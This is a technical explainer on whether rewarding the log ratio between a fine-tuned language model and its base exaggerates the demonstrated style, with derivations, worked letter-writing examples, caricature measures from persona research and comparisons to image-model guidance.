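# Does training on the log ratio of a fine-tuned model to its base exaggerate the demonstrated behavior?

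## What is the log ratio, and what would count as a caricature?

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers often fine-tune a general-purpose model, the base, by training it further on examples of the writing they want. For any text, the log ratio is the logarithm of the fine-tuned model's probability divided by the base model's. It measures how much more likely the extra training made that text. Engineers can use the log ratio to sort documents or as a reward for training a third model. The third model might learn the behavior in the examples as it stands, or it might learn an exaggerated version of whatever sets the examples apart from ordinary text.

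Suppose a company has several thousand letters by a courteous, cautious writer who thanks people for their patience, avoids promises and likes the word "perhaps". The company wants a model that answers its mail in the same style. A faithful model would write letters that could pass for that writer's, while an exaggerated one would thank the customer four times in one letter and hedge about facts that are certain, such as the day of the week.

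### From token probabilities to the log ratio

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of those numbers. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the training text more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the standard loss as the negative sum of the log probabilities of the actual tokens, so lowering the loss and raising the text's probability are the same thing. Fine-tuning on demonstrations runs this procedure on a small, chosen collection, such as the correspondent's letters. The model before that step is the base model, and the model after it is the tuned model. ("Base" only marks where this round of fine-tuning began. The base model may already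 have had plenty of other training.)

Write *x* for an incoming letter and *y* for a reply. The log ratio is

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t \log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

The log ratio of a reply is a sum over its tokens, so each token contributes its own term. For example, after the words "Your parcel will", the base model might give "arrive" a probability of 0.40 and "perhaps" a probability of 0.01, while the tuned model gives them 0.36 and 0.08. "Arrive" is still much more likely in the tuned model, but its log ratio is about −0.1, compared with about 2.1 for "perhaps". A reward based on the log ratio therefore favors "perhaps", whereas one based on the tuned model's probability alone would favor "arrive".

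### Why divide by the base model?

The tuned model's own log probability seems like a simpler reward than the log ratio, but one problem is that maximizing it pushes the policy toward short replies. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Imitation* that a token's log probability is never positive, so adding tokens can't raise the total. The log ratio doesn't have this built-in bias because its terms can be positive or negative.

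The other problem is that most of a text's probability is unrelated to the demonstrations. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) gave the argument that later work relies on. They split an input into a background part, such as stop words in text, and a part specific to the training data. If the two parts are independent, the probability of the whole is the product of their probabilities. If the model under study and a second "background" model also capture the background equally well, that factor cancels in the ratio and only the specific part remains. Their main case was bacterial genomes, where the raw probability of a sequence depended heavily on its share of G and C bases. Raw probability scored an AUROC of 0.626 at telling familiar bacteria from unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random familiar item above a random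 unfamiliar one, so guessing would score 0.5.

Ren and colleagues trained their background model on deliberately corrupted data. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, used the base model as the background model, which makes their score the log ratio, though they write it as base over tuned. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on posts from online newsgroups and tested which score could distinguish those posts from sentences in film reviews. The tuned model's raw probability had an AUROC of 0.008, meaning it ranked the film sentences as more typical than the posts nearly every time. The ratio had an AUROC of 1.000. The film sentences are short, which probably explains much of the reversal. Against full-length film reviews, the raw probability's AUROC rose to 0.755, and the ratio's was again 1.000.

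These are strong results for a detector, but a detector only ranks existing texts. Training pushes a policy toward texts that score high, including texts nobody would write, and a near-perfect AUROC doesn't guarantee that the score is reliable on those. The log ratio also cancels only the features to which both models assign similar probabilities. If the correspondent wrote dates in an old-fashioned way, fine-tuning will have made such dates more probable, and the log ratio will reward them along with the courtesy.

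The choice of denominator also affects what the ratio measures. Li and colleagues divide by a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning, so their reward reflects what the second half of training added. In the letters example, a habit the model had fully learned by the halfway point would earn almost no reward.

### The ratio as a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model writes texts, a reward function gives each one a number, and training makes the better-scoring texts more likely. The model in training is the policy. Left alone, it will chase the reward wherever that leads, so developers usually add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

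$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as *P* puts weight on texts that *Q* makes rare. With the log ratio as reward and the base model as anchor, the policy π maximizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The strength λ sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. The optimal policy multiplies each text's base probability by the ratio raised to the power λ, up to a constant.

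On-policy distillation, a popular training method, is a special case of the log-ratio objective. A student model writes its own text and a teacher model scores each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to having someone grade each of your chess moves, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is like hearing only who won, and fine-tuning on a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster. The loss is the KL divergence from student to teacher. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds and subtracts a reference model's log probability inside that loss and gets the objective above with λ equal to 1. So a company that distills its tuned model into a student this way is already rewarding the log ratio.

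At λ = 1 the reference model cancels, and the target is the tuned model. Above 1 it no longer cancels, and the target lies beyond the tuned model, on the far side from the base. Yang and colleagues call this reward extrapolation, and *$D^2$-OPD* (2026) builds on the same formulation. Such a target includes some exaggeration by construction, at least in log probabilities. But the company cares about how the letters come out, and the same change in log probability can change one habit a great deal and another hardly at all, so caricature has to be defined in terms of the letters themselves.

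### A definition that a test can fail

Choose a feature that a reader can count, say the share of sentences with a hedge in them. Have the base model, the tuned model and the trained policy answer the same incoming mail under the same sampling settings, and call the three rates *b*, *t* and *p*. The amplification is

$$A=\frac{p-b}{t-b}.$$

If the base model hedges in 10% of sentences, the tuned model in 30% and the policy in 50%, then *A* is 2, because the policy has moved twice as far from the base as the tuned model did. A value of 1 means the policy faithfully reproduces the tuned model's change from the base, and anything above 1 means it overshoots.

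Rates cannot exceed 100%, which can hide overshoot, so the log-odds scale is a better guide than the raw scale for common habits. Suppose 20% of the base model's letters contain a word of thanks, against 95% of the tuned model's and 99% of the policy's. On the raw scale, *A* is only 1.05. But the share of letters without thanks falls from 5% for the tuned model to 1% for the policy, and on the log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, *A* is about 1.4.

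A caricature is overshoot concentrated on the features that distinguish the demonstrations, with other features roughly where they were. Overshoot on one feature is therefore not enough to show a caricature. The test also needs control features, on which the base and tuned models agree, such as how often a letter opens with the recipient's name. For these controls, the plain difference between the policy and the tuned model is a better measure than *A*, whose denominator is close to zero.

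The word "caricature" fits the operation quite literally. *Caricature Generator* (Brennan, 1985) describes a program that draws caricatures by amplifying the differences between a face and a comparison face. The program moves each point of a line drawing away from the average face by a constant factor, as *Improved Automatic Caricature by Feature Normalization and Exaggeration* (Mo, Lewis and Neumann) explains. *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures* (Rhodes, Brennan and Carey, 1987) reports that people identified caricatures of familiar faces faster than accurate drawings. So if we judge the policy by whether its letters sound like the correspondent, a caricature may well pass more easily than a faithful copy.

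Exaggeration can also be measured against either the fine-tuned model or the demonstrations. If the correspondent hedged in 35% of sentences but the fine-tuned model hedges in only 30%, a policy that hedges in 35% overshoots the model but matches the correspondent. Anyone who still has the demonstrations should measure them too.

Loss of variety is the effect most easily mistaken for caricature. A policy might thank the customer exactly as often as the tuned model does but always in the same sentence, which reduces variety without exaggerating the behavior. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the KL loss in distillation is "mode seeking", meaning that it favors one behavior over a spread of several, so some narrowing can happen without any extrapolation. Persona prompts can have a similar effect. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that more complex personas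 pushed models' internal representations into narrower, more homogeneous regions.

Narrowing can also shift the rates, and the controls help distinguish it from caricature. A policy that always takes the most likely option will tend to push a habit found in 60% of letters toward 100% and one found in 30% toward zero, whether or not the base model shares the habit. Caricature makes the 30% habit more frequent if the base model shows it less often, and leaves the 60% habit unchanged if the base model shares it.

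Broken text is easier to spot. A reply that repeats "perhaps" forty times has a very high hedge rate, but no reader would think the correspondent wrote it. Checking fluency, with human readers or the base model's probabilities, catches most broken text.

Improvement is harder to separate from caricature, because both can push *A* above 1. Yang and colleagues trained students with λ above 1 on mathematics and programming and got higher scores than with plain distillation, in some settings higher than the teachers' own. If *A* measured accuracy instead of hedging, it would exceed 1 there, and the change would be an improvement. In the letters, added hedges show that the policy has become better at being careful if they attach to delivery dates that really are uncertain, but not if they attach to the customer's own name. The feature count doesn't distinguish these cases, so the test needs a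 separate judgment of quality.

### Measures from simulated people

The most developed measures of caricature in language models come from research that prompts models to play members of social groups. None of this research trains on the log ratio, but the measurement problem is much the same. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) notes that "a complete distortion is not a caricature" and takes two conditions from the study of drawn caricature. The output must be distinguishable from a default, which the paper calls individuation, and it must exaggerate the traits that distinguish it.

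Their procedure uses two defaults, the model writing on a topic as an unspecified "person" and the model writing as a given persona with no topic. To measure individuation, they train a classifier to tell the persona's texts on the topic from the person's, and they report its accuracy. To measure exaggeration, they find the words that statistically distinguish the two defaults, use those words to build an axis in a space of numerical text representations, and locate the persona's texts on the topic along it. A score of 0 means the texts are at the same point on the axis as the person's texts, and a score of 1 means they are at the same point as the persona's texts with no topic.

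The CoMPosT score has the same form as *A*, where 1 is the target, but a CoMPosT score of 1 means that the persona has crowded out the topic. A text can therefore count as a caricature at a score well below 1. The comparison doesn't include real members of the group.

With GPT-4, 15 personas and a wide range of topics, the classifier distinguished every persona from the default with better-than-chance accuracy. In simulated forum posts, exaggeration was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas, and higher on broad topics such as health than on specific questions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the measure, since their simulated women wrote about vacuum cleaners and housework but still got low exaggeration scores. The measure is still used, and *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulations with language-model agents, includes both scores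 as a benchmark task.

Later work brings in real people. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, compared where Democrats and Republicans place themselves on survey scales with where models place the two parties. They fitted the equation

$$\text{predicted mean}=(1+\gamma)\cdot\text{group mean}-\gamma\cdot\text{contrast group mean}.$$

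If the contrast group stands in for the base model, 1 + γ equals *A*. On questions from the American National Election Studies, the average γ ranged from 0.59 to 1.66 across six models and was 0.44 for human respondents who guessed at the parties' positions. People also exaggerated, but less than the models did. The values behind these averages varied widely, and on a questionnaire about moral values, one of the six models had a negative γ.

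Jeoung and colleagues also define how representative a trait is of a group as a likelihood ratio, the trait's frequency in the group divided by its frequency in the comparison group. The logarithm of this ratio is the log ratio. Their example is red hair, which dominates the stereotype of Irish people even though only about 10% of people of Irish descent have it, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide. Similarly, "perhaps" has a high ratio after "Your parcel will" but is still an unlikely next word.

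Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, turned respondents' answers from the 2020 election survey into persona descriptions, asked models to rate each persona's warmth toward both parties from 0 to 100, and compared the results with the respondents' own ratings. With full descriptions, the gap between a persona's warmth toward its own party and toward the other was 15 points wider than among the respondents. Deleting the lines of the form "You love" and "You hate", which came from ratings of 90 and above or 10 and below, brought the gap back to the survey's value. The exaggeration therefore came at least partly from wording that turned a rating into an instruction. The same deletion did not change the personas' views of their opponents' character. Every simulated Democrat still called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated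 Republican said the same of Democrats, until the line naming the persona's party was also deleted. A policy could likewise hedge the right amount and still thank people too often, so *A* needs to be measured separately for each feature.

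## What policy does maximizing the log ratio produce?

The training objective is λ times the log ratio, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. This objective has an exact solution, so before training anything, a developer can calculate how much the optimal policy exaggerates the demonstrated behavior.

### Deriving the optimum

Fix one incoming letter *x*. The reward and the penalty are both averages over the policy's own replies, so they combine into a single average:

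$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\lambda\log p_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\log p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first two terms are the logarithm of a product of powers. Dividing that product by its sum over all possible replies, *Z*, turns it into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{1-\lambda}\,p_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)^{\lambda}}{Z(x)}.$$

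Substituting this back into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\log Z(x)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

*Z* doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the only optimum.

At λ = 1 the base model's exponent is zero and *Z* is 1, so the optimum is the tuned model, as in ordinary on-policy distillation.

At λ = 0 the optimum is the base model, and values between 0 and 1 give a blend. Above 1 the base model's exponent is negative, so a reply loses probability for being something the base model would have written anyway. In logarithms,

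$$\log\pi^*=\log p_{\text{tuned}}+(\lambda-1)\,r-\log Z.$$

Yang and colleagues omit the last term of this formula, while Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) include it in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*. The term matters when counting how often a habit appears. When λ is above 1 and the two models differ, *Z* is greater than 1, so a reply with a log ratio of zero becomes rarer. A reply becomes more common than it is under the tuned model only if its log ratio is above log *Z* / (λ − 1), which is never below the average log ratio of the tuned model's own replies. Extrapolation therefore favors replies that are more typical of the demonstrations than the tuned model's average reply.

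### Changing the anchor

Developers often start training from the tuned model and penalize departures from it, rather than from the base. The two penalties differ by exactly the average log ratio:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{tuned}})+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)].$$

Yang and colleagues use this identity to rewrite their objective as a reward with weight λ − 1 and a penalty anchored at the tuned model. Dividing the objective by λ − 1 gives the reward weight 1 and the penalty a coefficient β = 1/(λ − 1), so λ = 1 + 1/β.

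With this anchor, no finite penalty gives back the tuned model. A coefficient of 1 gives λ = 2, and a coefficient of 0.1 gives λ = 11. With the anchor at the base, the same coefficients give λ = 1 and λ = 10. A coefficient of 0.1 is ordinary in reinforcement learning with other rewards, and Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, used it in several experiments. A developer who carried it over to the log ratio would get extreme extrapolation with either anchor. (These conversions assume that the reward is the plain sum over tokens. Dividing it by the reply's length, or rescaling it within a batch, changes λ.)

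The anchor can also be a third model, such as a small student that will answer the mail more cheaply. Fang, Wang and Pei (2026), in *D²-OPD*, describe a method of this kind called Direct-OPD. Its reward compares the tuned model with its own base, while its penalty, with coefficient α, keeps the policy near the student's starting point. The optimum is

$$\pi^*\propto p_{\text{student}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}}{p_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

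When the student differs from the base model, even an exponent of 1 doesn't reproduce the tuned model. Suppose thanks appear in 10% of the base model's letters, 30% of the tuned model's and 5% of the student's. Fine-tuning multiplied the odds of thanks by about 3.9, and the same factor raises the student's rate from 5% to about 17%, which is below the tuned model's 30%.

A developer could instead use the student's starting point as both the anchor and the denominator of the ratio. At any strength other than 1, the reward then also reflects every difference between a large model and a small one, including differences in knowledge. Yang and colleagues argue that the tuned model's own base gives a cleaner signal, though using it requires running a second large model during training.

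### Converting between scales

Suppose the tuned model was trained by reinforcement learning on some reward, with a KL penalty toward the base of coefficient β. Liu and colleagues prove that the mixture base^(1−λ) × tuned^λ is then exactly the model that the same reward would have produced with coefficient β/λ, so setting λ = 2 is equivalent to halving the penalty. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same conversion to image generators.

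A model that a company fine-tuned on letters has no such history. The algebra still holds, but it represents the correspondent's style as a compromise between some underlying preference and the base model's tendencies, and setting λ above 1 weakens the base model's influence. If the correspondent already hedged exactly as much as they wanted to, weakening that influence doesn't bring the letters closer to their preference.

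Image generators use similar arithmetic, called guidance. They combine a conditional prediction, which uses the caption, with an unconditional one, which ignores it, and amplify the difference. The conditional model corresponds to the tuned model and the unconditional model to the base. The numbering of the scale varies between papers, with the conditional model at 1 in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) and at 0 in *Optimizing Hierarchical Image VAEs for Sample Quality* (2022).

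| What the setting measures | λ | Setting for λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the log ratio, penalty toward the base with weight 1 (Yang and colleagues) | the weight | 2 |
| KL coefficient β toward the base, reward weight 1 | 1/β | 0.5 |
| KL coefficient β toward the tuned model, reward weight 1 | 1 + 1/β | 1 |
| New KL coefficient β′ for a model trained at β (Liu and colleagues) | β/β′ | 0.05 if β was 0.1 |
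| Extrapolation coefficient β, counted from the tuned model (Fang and colleagues) | 1 + β | 1 |
| Guidance scale γ, with the conditional model at 1 (*Understanding Mode Collapse*) | γ | 2 |
| Guidance weight *w*, with the conditional model at 0 (*Optimizing Hierarchical Image VAEs*) | 1 + *w* | 1 |

The row for Fang and colleagues applies only when they extrapolate along the difference between the tuned model and its reference, because their full method mixes two directions. At their default setting the coefficient can reach 19 (λ = 20), but a separate limit on the distance from the tuned model often keeps it lower.

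### A habit that is present or absent

Suppose replies differ only in whether they contain one habit. The formula for π* then applies to two options, *Z* cancels from their odds, and

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{policy})=\lambda\operatorname{logit}(\text{tuned})+(1-\lambda)\operatorname{logit}(\text{base}),$$

where the logit of a rate *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On the log-odds scale, the amplification *A* equals λ exactly. The rates themselves can move much further:

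| Base | Tuned | λ = 1.25 | λ = 1.4 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 36% | 47% | 86% |
| 10% | 20% | 23% | 26% | 36% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 5% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 1.1% |

In the first row, a strength of 1.25 raises the rate from 20% to 36%, a much larger increase than the quarter a reader might expect. Measured in percentage points, the change from the base is 1.8 times the tuned model's at λ = 1.25 and 4.5 times at λ = 2. The first two rows have the same tuned rate, and their results differ only because the base model shows one habit ten times as often as the other. In the last row, a phrase that the correspondent used sparingly almost disappears, which is the opposite of exaggeration.

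The third row shows how a control feature should behave. But a control's rate stays the same only if the control is unrelated to the features that changed. Suppose thanks appear in 10% of the base model's letters and 30% of the tuned model's, and postscripts appear in 20% of both. The two are independent in the base model, but in the tuned model half of the letters with thanks also have a postscript, compared with 7% of the others. At λ = 2, postscripts rise to 57%, because letters with both thanks and a postscript have by far the highest log ratio. Thanks rise to 70%, not the 62% that the two-way formula gives. In general, a small increase in λ makes a feature more common if the feature is positively correlated with the log ratio among the policy's own replies.

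### What happens without a penalty?

Suppose a letter has only three possible replies: a plain one, a curt one, and an effusive one that neither model often writes.

| Reply | Base | Tuned | Log ratio | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | λ = 5 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 60% | 0.18 | 64% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Curt | 49.9% | 39% | −0.25 | 27% | 11% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Effusive | 0.1% | 1% | 2.30 | 9% | 48% | 99% | 100% |

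Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the reply with the highest log ratio. Here that is the effusive reply, which the tuned model writes only 1% of the time. It has the highest ratio because fine-tuning made it ten times more likely, while the usual answer became only modestly more likely.

The penalty limits this effect, but less so as λ grows. At λ = 2, the plain reply is still the most common, and its share has risen slightly. By λ = 3 the effusive reply has overtaken it, and by λ = 5 the model gives almost no other reply. A developer who tried only λ = 1.5 and λ = 2 might see a slightly livelier model and not suspect that a small further increase would make the effusive reply the most common.

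The log ratio is also least reliable for rare texts, because it is hard to check a model's probability for something it almost never writes. If the base model's probability for a text is too low by a factor of *k*, the text's weight in the target is too high by a factor of *k*^(λ−1). Fang and colleagues prove that, with a fixed coefficient, an extrapolated target can give any chosen share of its probability to tokens that the tuned model rarely writes, even when the error in the score is arbitrarily small on average. For example, suppose some tokens have a combined probability of 0.1% in the tuned model, and their log ratio comes out at 6.9 when it should be zero. The root-mean-square error under the tuned model is only about 0.2, but at λ = 2 those tokens get half of the probability.

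### Features that vary by degree

Other features, such as the warmth of a letter, come in degrees. A simple model gives warmth a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, with mean 0 and variance σ_b² under the base model and mean *m* and variance σ_t² under the tuned model. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a quadratic, and a weighted sum of quadratics is another quadratic, so the optimum is again Gaussian whenever it exists:

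$$\frac{1}{\sigma_*^2}=\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_t^2}-\frac{\lambda-1}{\sigma_b^2},\qquad \mu_*=\lambda m\,\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

If the variances are equal, the spread stays the same and the mean moves to λ*m*. At λ = 2, the average letter is twice as far from the base as the tuned model's average letter, and increasing λ moves it further without limit.

A narrower tuned model gives less overshoot. If its variance is half the base model's, then at λ = 2 the mean is 1.33*m* and the standard deviation is 18% smaller than the tuned model's. The mean never passes 2*m*, however large λ gets, because the log ratio peaks there and warmer letters score lower. Fine-tuning on one person's letters probably narrows the distribution of most features, so a large λ may reduce variety more than it increases exaggeration.

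The risk is greatest when the tuned model is broader than the base model. If its variance is twice the base model's, then at λ = 1.5 the mean is 3*m* and the standard deviation is 1.4 times the tuned model's. At λ = 2 the formula for 1/σ_*² reaches zero, so no valid distribution exists. *Optimizing Hierarchical Image VAEs* gives the same condition for guidance, that the optimum exists only if (λ − 1)/σ_b² is less than λ/σ_t². Beyond that point, letters get more weight the further out they are. If replies have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so an optimum always exists, but it can be at the extreme end of the scale.

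### When exact tilting doesn't exaggerate

In all of these examples, fine-tuning changes how often or how strongly something happens. It may instead select a kind of writing that the base model already produces. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) gives an example in which the base distribution is two equal, well-separated clusters and the conditional distribution is one of them. Within that cluster the ratio of the two probabilities is nearly constant, so raising it to a power changes almost nothing, and the optimum is approximately the conditional distribution at every strength of 1 or more.

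Suppose that 5% of the base model's letters already read exactly like the correspondent's, and that fine-tuning raises this share to 100%. Thanks appear in 30% of those letters and in 10% of all others, so the base model's overall rate is 11% and the tuned model's is 30%. The two-way formula applied to these rates gives 60% at λ = 2. But if a whole letter is enough to tell the two kinds apart, every letter in the correspondent's style has the same log ratio, log 20, and the true optimum stays at 30%. Whether the optimum exaggerates the demonstrated behavior therefore depends on how fine-tuning changed the model, which can't be determined from the base and tuned rates of a single habit.

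### Tilting tokens or whole texts

Multiplying each reply's probability by a power of its ratio is often called tilting. The derivation so far tilts whole replies, which requires summing over all possible replies to compute *Z*. Because that sum is infeasible, software usually tilts one token at a time, applying the same formula to the next-token probabilities and normalizing them at every position.

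At λ = 1 the two versions agree. At other strengths they generally don't. After the text so far, *h*, the whole-text optimum chooses the next token *v* with probability

$$\pi^*(v\mid h)\propto p_{\text{tuned}}(v\mid h)^{\lambda}\,p_{\text{base}}(v\mid h)^{1-\lambda}\,H(h,v),$$

where *H* is the sum of tuned^λ × base^(1−λ) over everything that could follow *v*. The token-level version leaves out *H*.

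Researchers have mostly studied this gap in the simpler problem of raising a single model's probabilities to a power, which corresponds to using a reference that gives every text the same probability. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that the whole-text version equals the token-level version times a factor that depends on what could follow the token, and that the two versions are the same at the last token. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that with one model, this factor favors tokens whose continuations are more predictable. With two models and λ above 1, *H* increases as the models disagree more about what comes next.

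Suppose both models begin half of their letters with "Unfortunately" and half with "Regarding". After "Unfortunately" they write the same things and never hedge. After "Regarding" the base model hedges 1% of the time and the tuned model 20%, so the tuned model hedges in 10% of all letters. At λ = 2, token-level tilting leaves the openings at 50% each and hedges in 43% of all letters. Whole-text tilting begins 82% of letters with "Regarding", because that opening leads to the hedge, and hedges in 71% of all letters.

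Token-level tilting can exaggerate more than whole-text tilting. Take the base model that already writes 5% of its letters in the correspondent's style, and suppose the thanks come in the first word, before anything else has revealed the style. At that word, the probability of thanks is 11% under the base model and 30% under the fine-tuned model, so token-level tilting raises it to 60%, although the whole-text optimum is 30%. Once the text so far makes the style clear, the two models agree and the exaggeration stops. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* describes a similar effect in image generation. The generator removes noise step by step, the two clusters overlap while the noise is high, and the guided samples don't follow the tilted distribution.

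Whether a policy is trained toward the whole-text optimum or the token-level target depends on the training code. A reinforcement-learning method that scores the finished reply and credits every token with the total aims at the whole-text optimum. On-policy distillation usually credits each token only with its own log ratio. Li, Chen and colleagues note that this treats the text so far as fixed and ignores how an early choice changes what comes later. Extrapolated distillation therefore aims at the token-level target. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) explicitly uses the token-level mixture as the teacher. It also repeats the procedure, replacing the tuned model with the new one. If each round reached its target, the strengths would multiply, so two rounds at λ = 1.5 would give a strength of 2.25.

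The gap may be small in practice. Liu and colleagues compared token-level mixtures with models retrained at the matching KL coefficients. On a toy task that rewarded summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, the two had similar length distributions. On summaries of Reddit posts, a judge model's preferences were similar for the two, even at λ = 2, 5 and 10. But Liu and colleagues didn't count individual habits in either comparison, and the "Regarding" example shows that the two could differ there.

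### Why training may miss the optimum

A policy can learn only from the replies it samples. In the three-reply example, a policy that starts from the base model at first samples the effusive reply about once in a thousand attempts, even if the target at λ = 5 assigns that reply a probability of 99%.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, work out the expected speed for a two-way choice. If *p* is the policy's current rate and *q* the rate at the optimum, the log-odds move at a speed proportional to

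$$p(1-p)\big(\operatorname{logit}q-\operatorname{logit}p\big).$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.16 for a habit that the policy shows 20% of the time, 0.01 at 1% and 0.0007 at 0.07%. Raising λ changes *q* but not this factor, so it has little effect on a habit that the policy almost never shows.

To test this, they fine-tuned teachers to end a list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs, a mistake the students almost never made. After 42 steps of ordinary on-policy distillation, the students' error rate had risen by less than 0.05 percentage points in all four model families. Raising λ to 1.4 made a difference in only one run, even though most of the target's probability was then on the error. Training on the teacher's own choices at the same points, which doesn't have the factor *p*(1 − *p*), raised the error rate by 13 to 23 points in the same number of steps.

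These students could still learn the error. When Li, Jiang and colleagues continued ordinary distillation for 210 steps with one student, the error appeared in three of eight runs. The equation also predicted the timing poorly. It predicted a rise of 1.7 points in the first 42 steps, when there was almost none, and it didn't predict the later jumps. One likely reason is that a network's decisions share parameters, so training on one also changes others. The absence of exaggeration in a short run is therefore weak evidence that a longer run would show none.

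Noise is another obstacle when training estimates the log ratio from one sampled token at a time, because the extrapolated part of the signal adds variance in proportion to (λ − 1)². On one pair of models, Li, Chen and colleagues measured 12.6 times as much total variance at λ = 2 as at λ = 1. They propose extrapolating the model's internal activations instead, which avoids this noise, but their student overshot its target. At λ = 1.25, it moved 1.69 times as far as the tuned model had along the tuned model's direction of change.

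## What does strong guidance do to images?

Most practical experience with strengths above 1 comes from image generation. Nearly every diffusion model that makes good pictures from captions amplifies a log ratio while it samples, often about fivefold. That ratio usually compares the model's prediction given the caption to its prediction without the caption. A few experiments instead compare a fine-tuned image model with its base, as the company would with its letters.

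### How guidance enters the sampling

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to images and teaching a network to remove it. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, typically over 20 to 50 steps. At each step the network estimates the score, the gradient of the log probability of noisy images, which gives the direction of change that makes the current picture more probable fastest. Many systems do this in a latent space, a compressed representation that a decoder turns into pixels at the end. Flow-matching models predict a velocity instead of the score, but the same arithmetic applies.

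Ho and Salimans introduced classifier-free guidance in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). Developers hide the caption in about 10% of the training examples, so a single network learns to predict both with a caption and without one. During sampling it makes both predictions at every step, and the sampler follows

$$s_{\text{guided}}(x_t)=s(x_t)+\lambda\,\big[s(x_t\mid c)-s(x_t)\big],$$

where *x*_t is the noisy image at step *t* and *c* is the caption. The bracket is the gradient of the log ratio between the captioned and uncaptioned distributions, so guidance makes the picture more typical of its caption than of images in general. Common strengths are well above 1. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, followed standard practice and used 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 5 for the larger Stable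 Diffusion XL.

### Guided images fit their class better but vary less

In *MCLR*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how guidance affects models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. These models are given a class label, such as a breed of dog, instead of a caption. The main score is the Fréchet distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generated ones cover. The Inception Score rises when a classifier confidently identifies what each image shows and the images together span many classes.

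| Model | Fréchet distance | Precision | Recall | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, unguided | 95.2 | 0.705 | 0.614 | 60 |
| EDM2-S, guided | 43.8 | 0.800 | 0.565 | 127 |
| EDM2-L, unguided | 67.7 | 0.753 | 0.610 | 250 |
| EDM2-L, guided | 39.9 | 0.844 | 0.512 | 360 |
| VAR-d24, unguided | 182.1 | 0.672 | 0.623 | 68 |
| VAR-d24, guided | 45.1 | 0.798 | 0.542 | 111 |

Li, Jia and colleagues tried a range of guidance strengths for each model, from 1.1 to 4 for the EDM2 models, and the table shows the strength that gave the lowest Fréchet distance. The EDM2 models are diffusion models. VAR-d24 builds images from discrete tokens, much as a language model builds text, and it shows the same trade-off.

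In all three cases, the guided images were easier to classify but covered less of the variety in real photographs. This resembles the finding that people recognized drawn caricatures faster than accurate portraits, but we can't tell from these scores whether the guided images were more typical of their class than real photographs are. The Fréchet distance also fell, so as a group the guided images were closer to real photographs than the unguided ones were. The unguided models must then make errors that guidance offsets. At higher guidance strengths, precision keeps rising for a while, recall keeps falling, and the colors become oversaturated.

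### Why the colors saturate

*Angle Domain Guidance* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) linked the garish colors to the norm of the latents, which is their distance from zero. In images generated with Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 100 captions, stronger guidance gave latents with a larger norm, and these decoded to more saturated images. For the caption "A bathroom with a toilet and a bathtub", weak guidance failed to match the caption and strong guidance distorted the colors.

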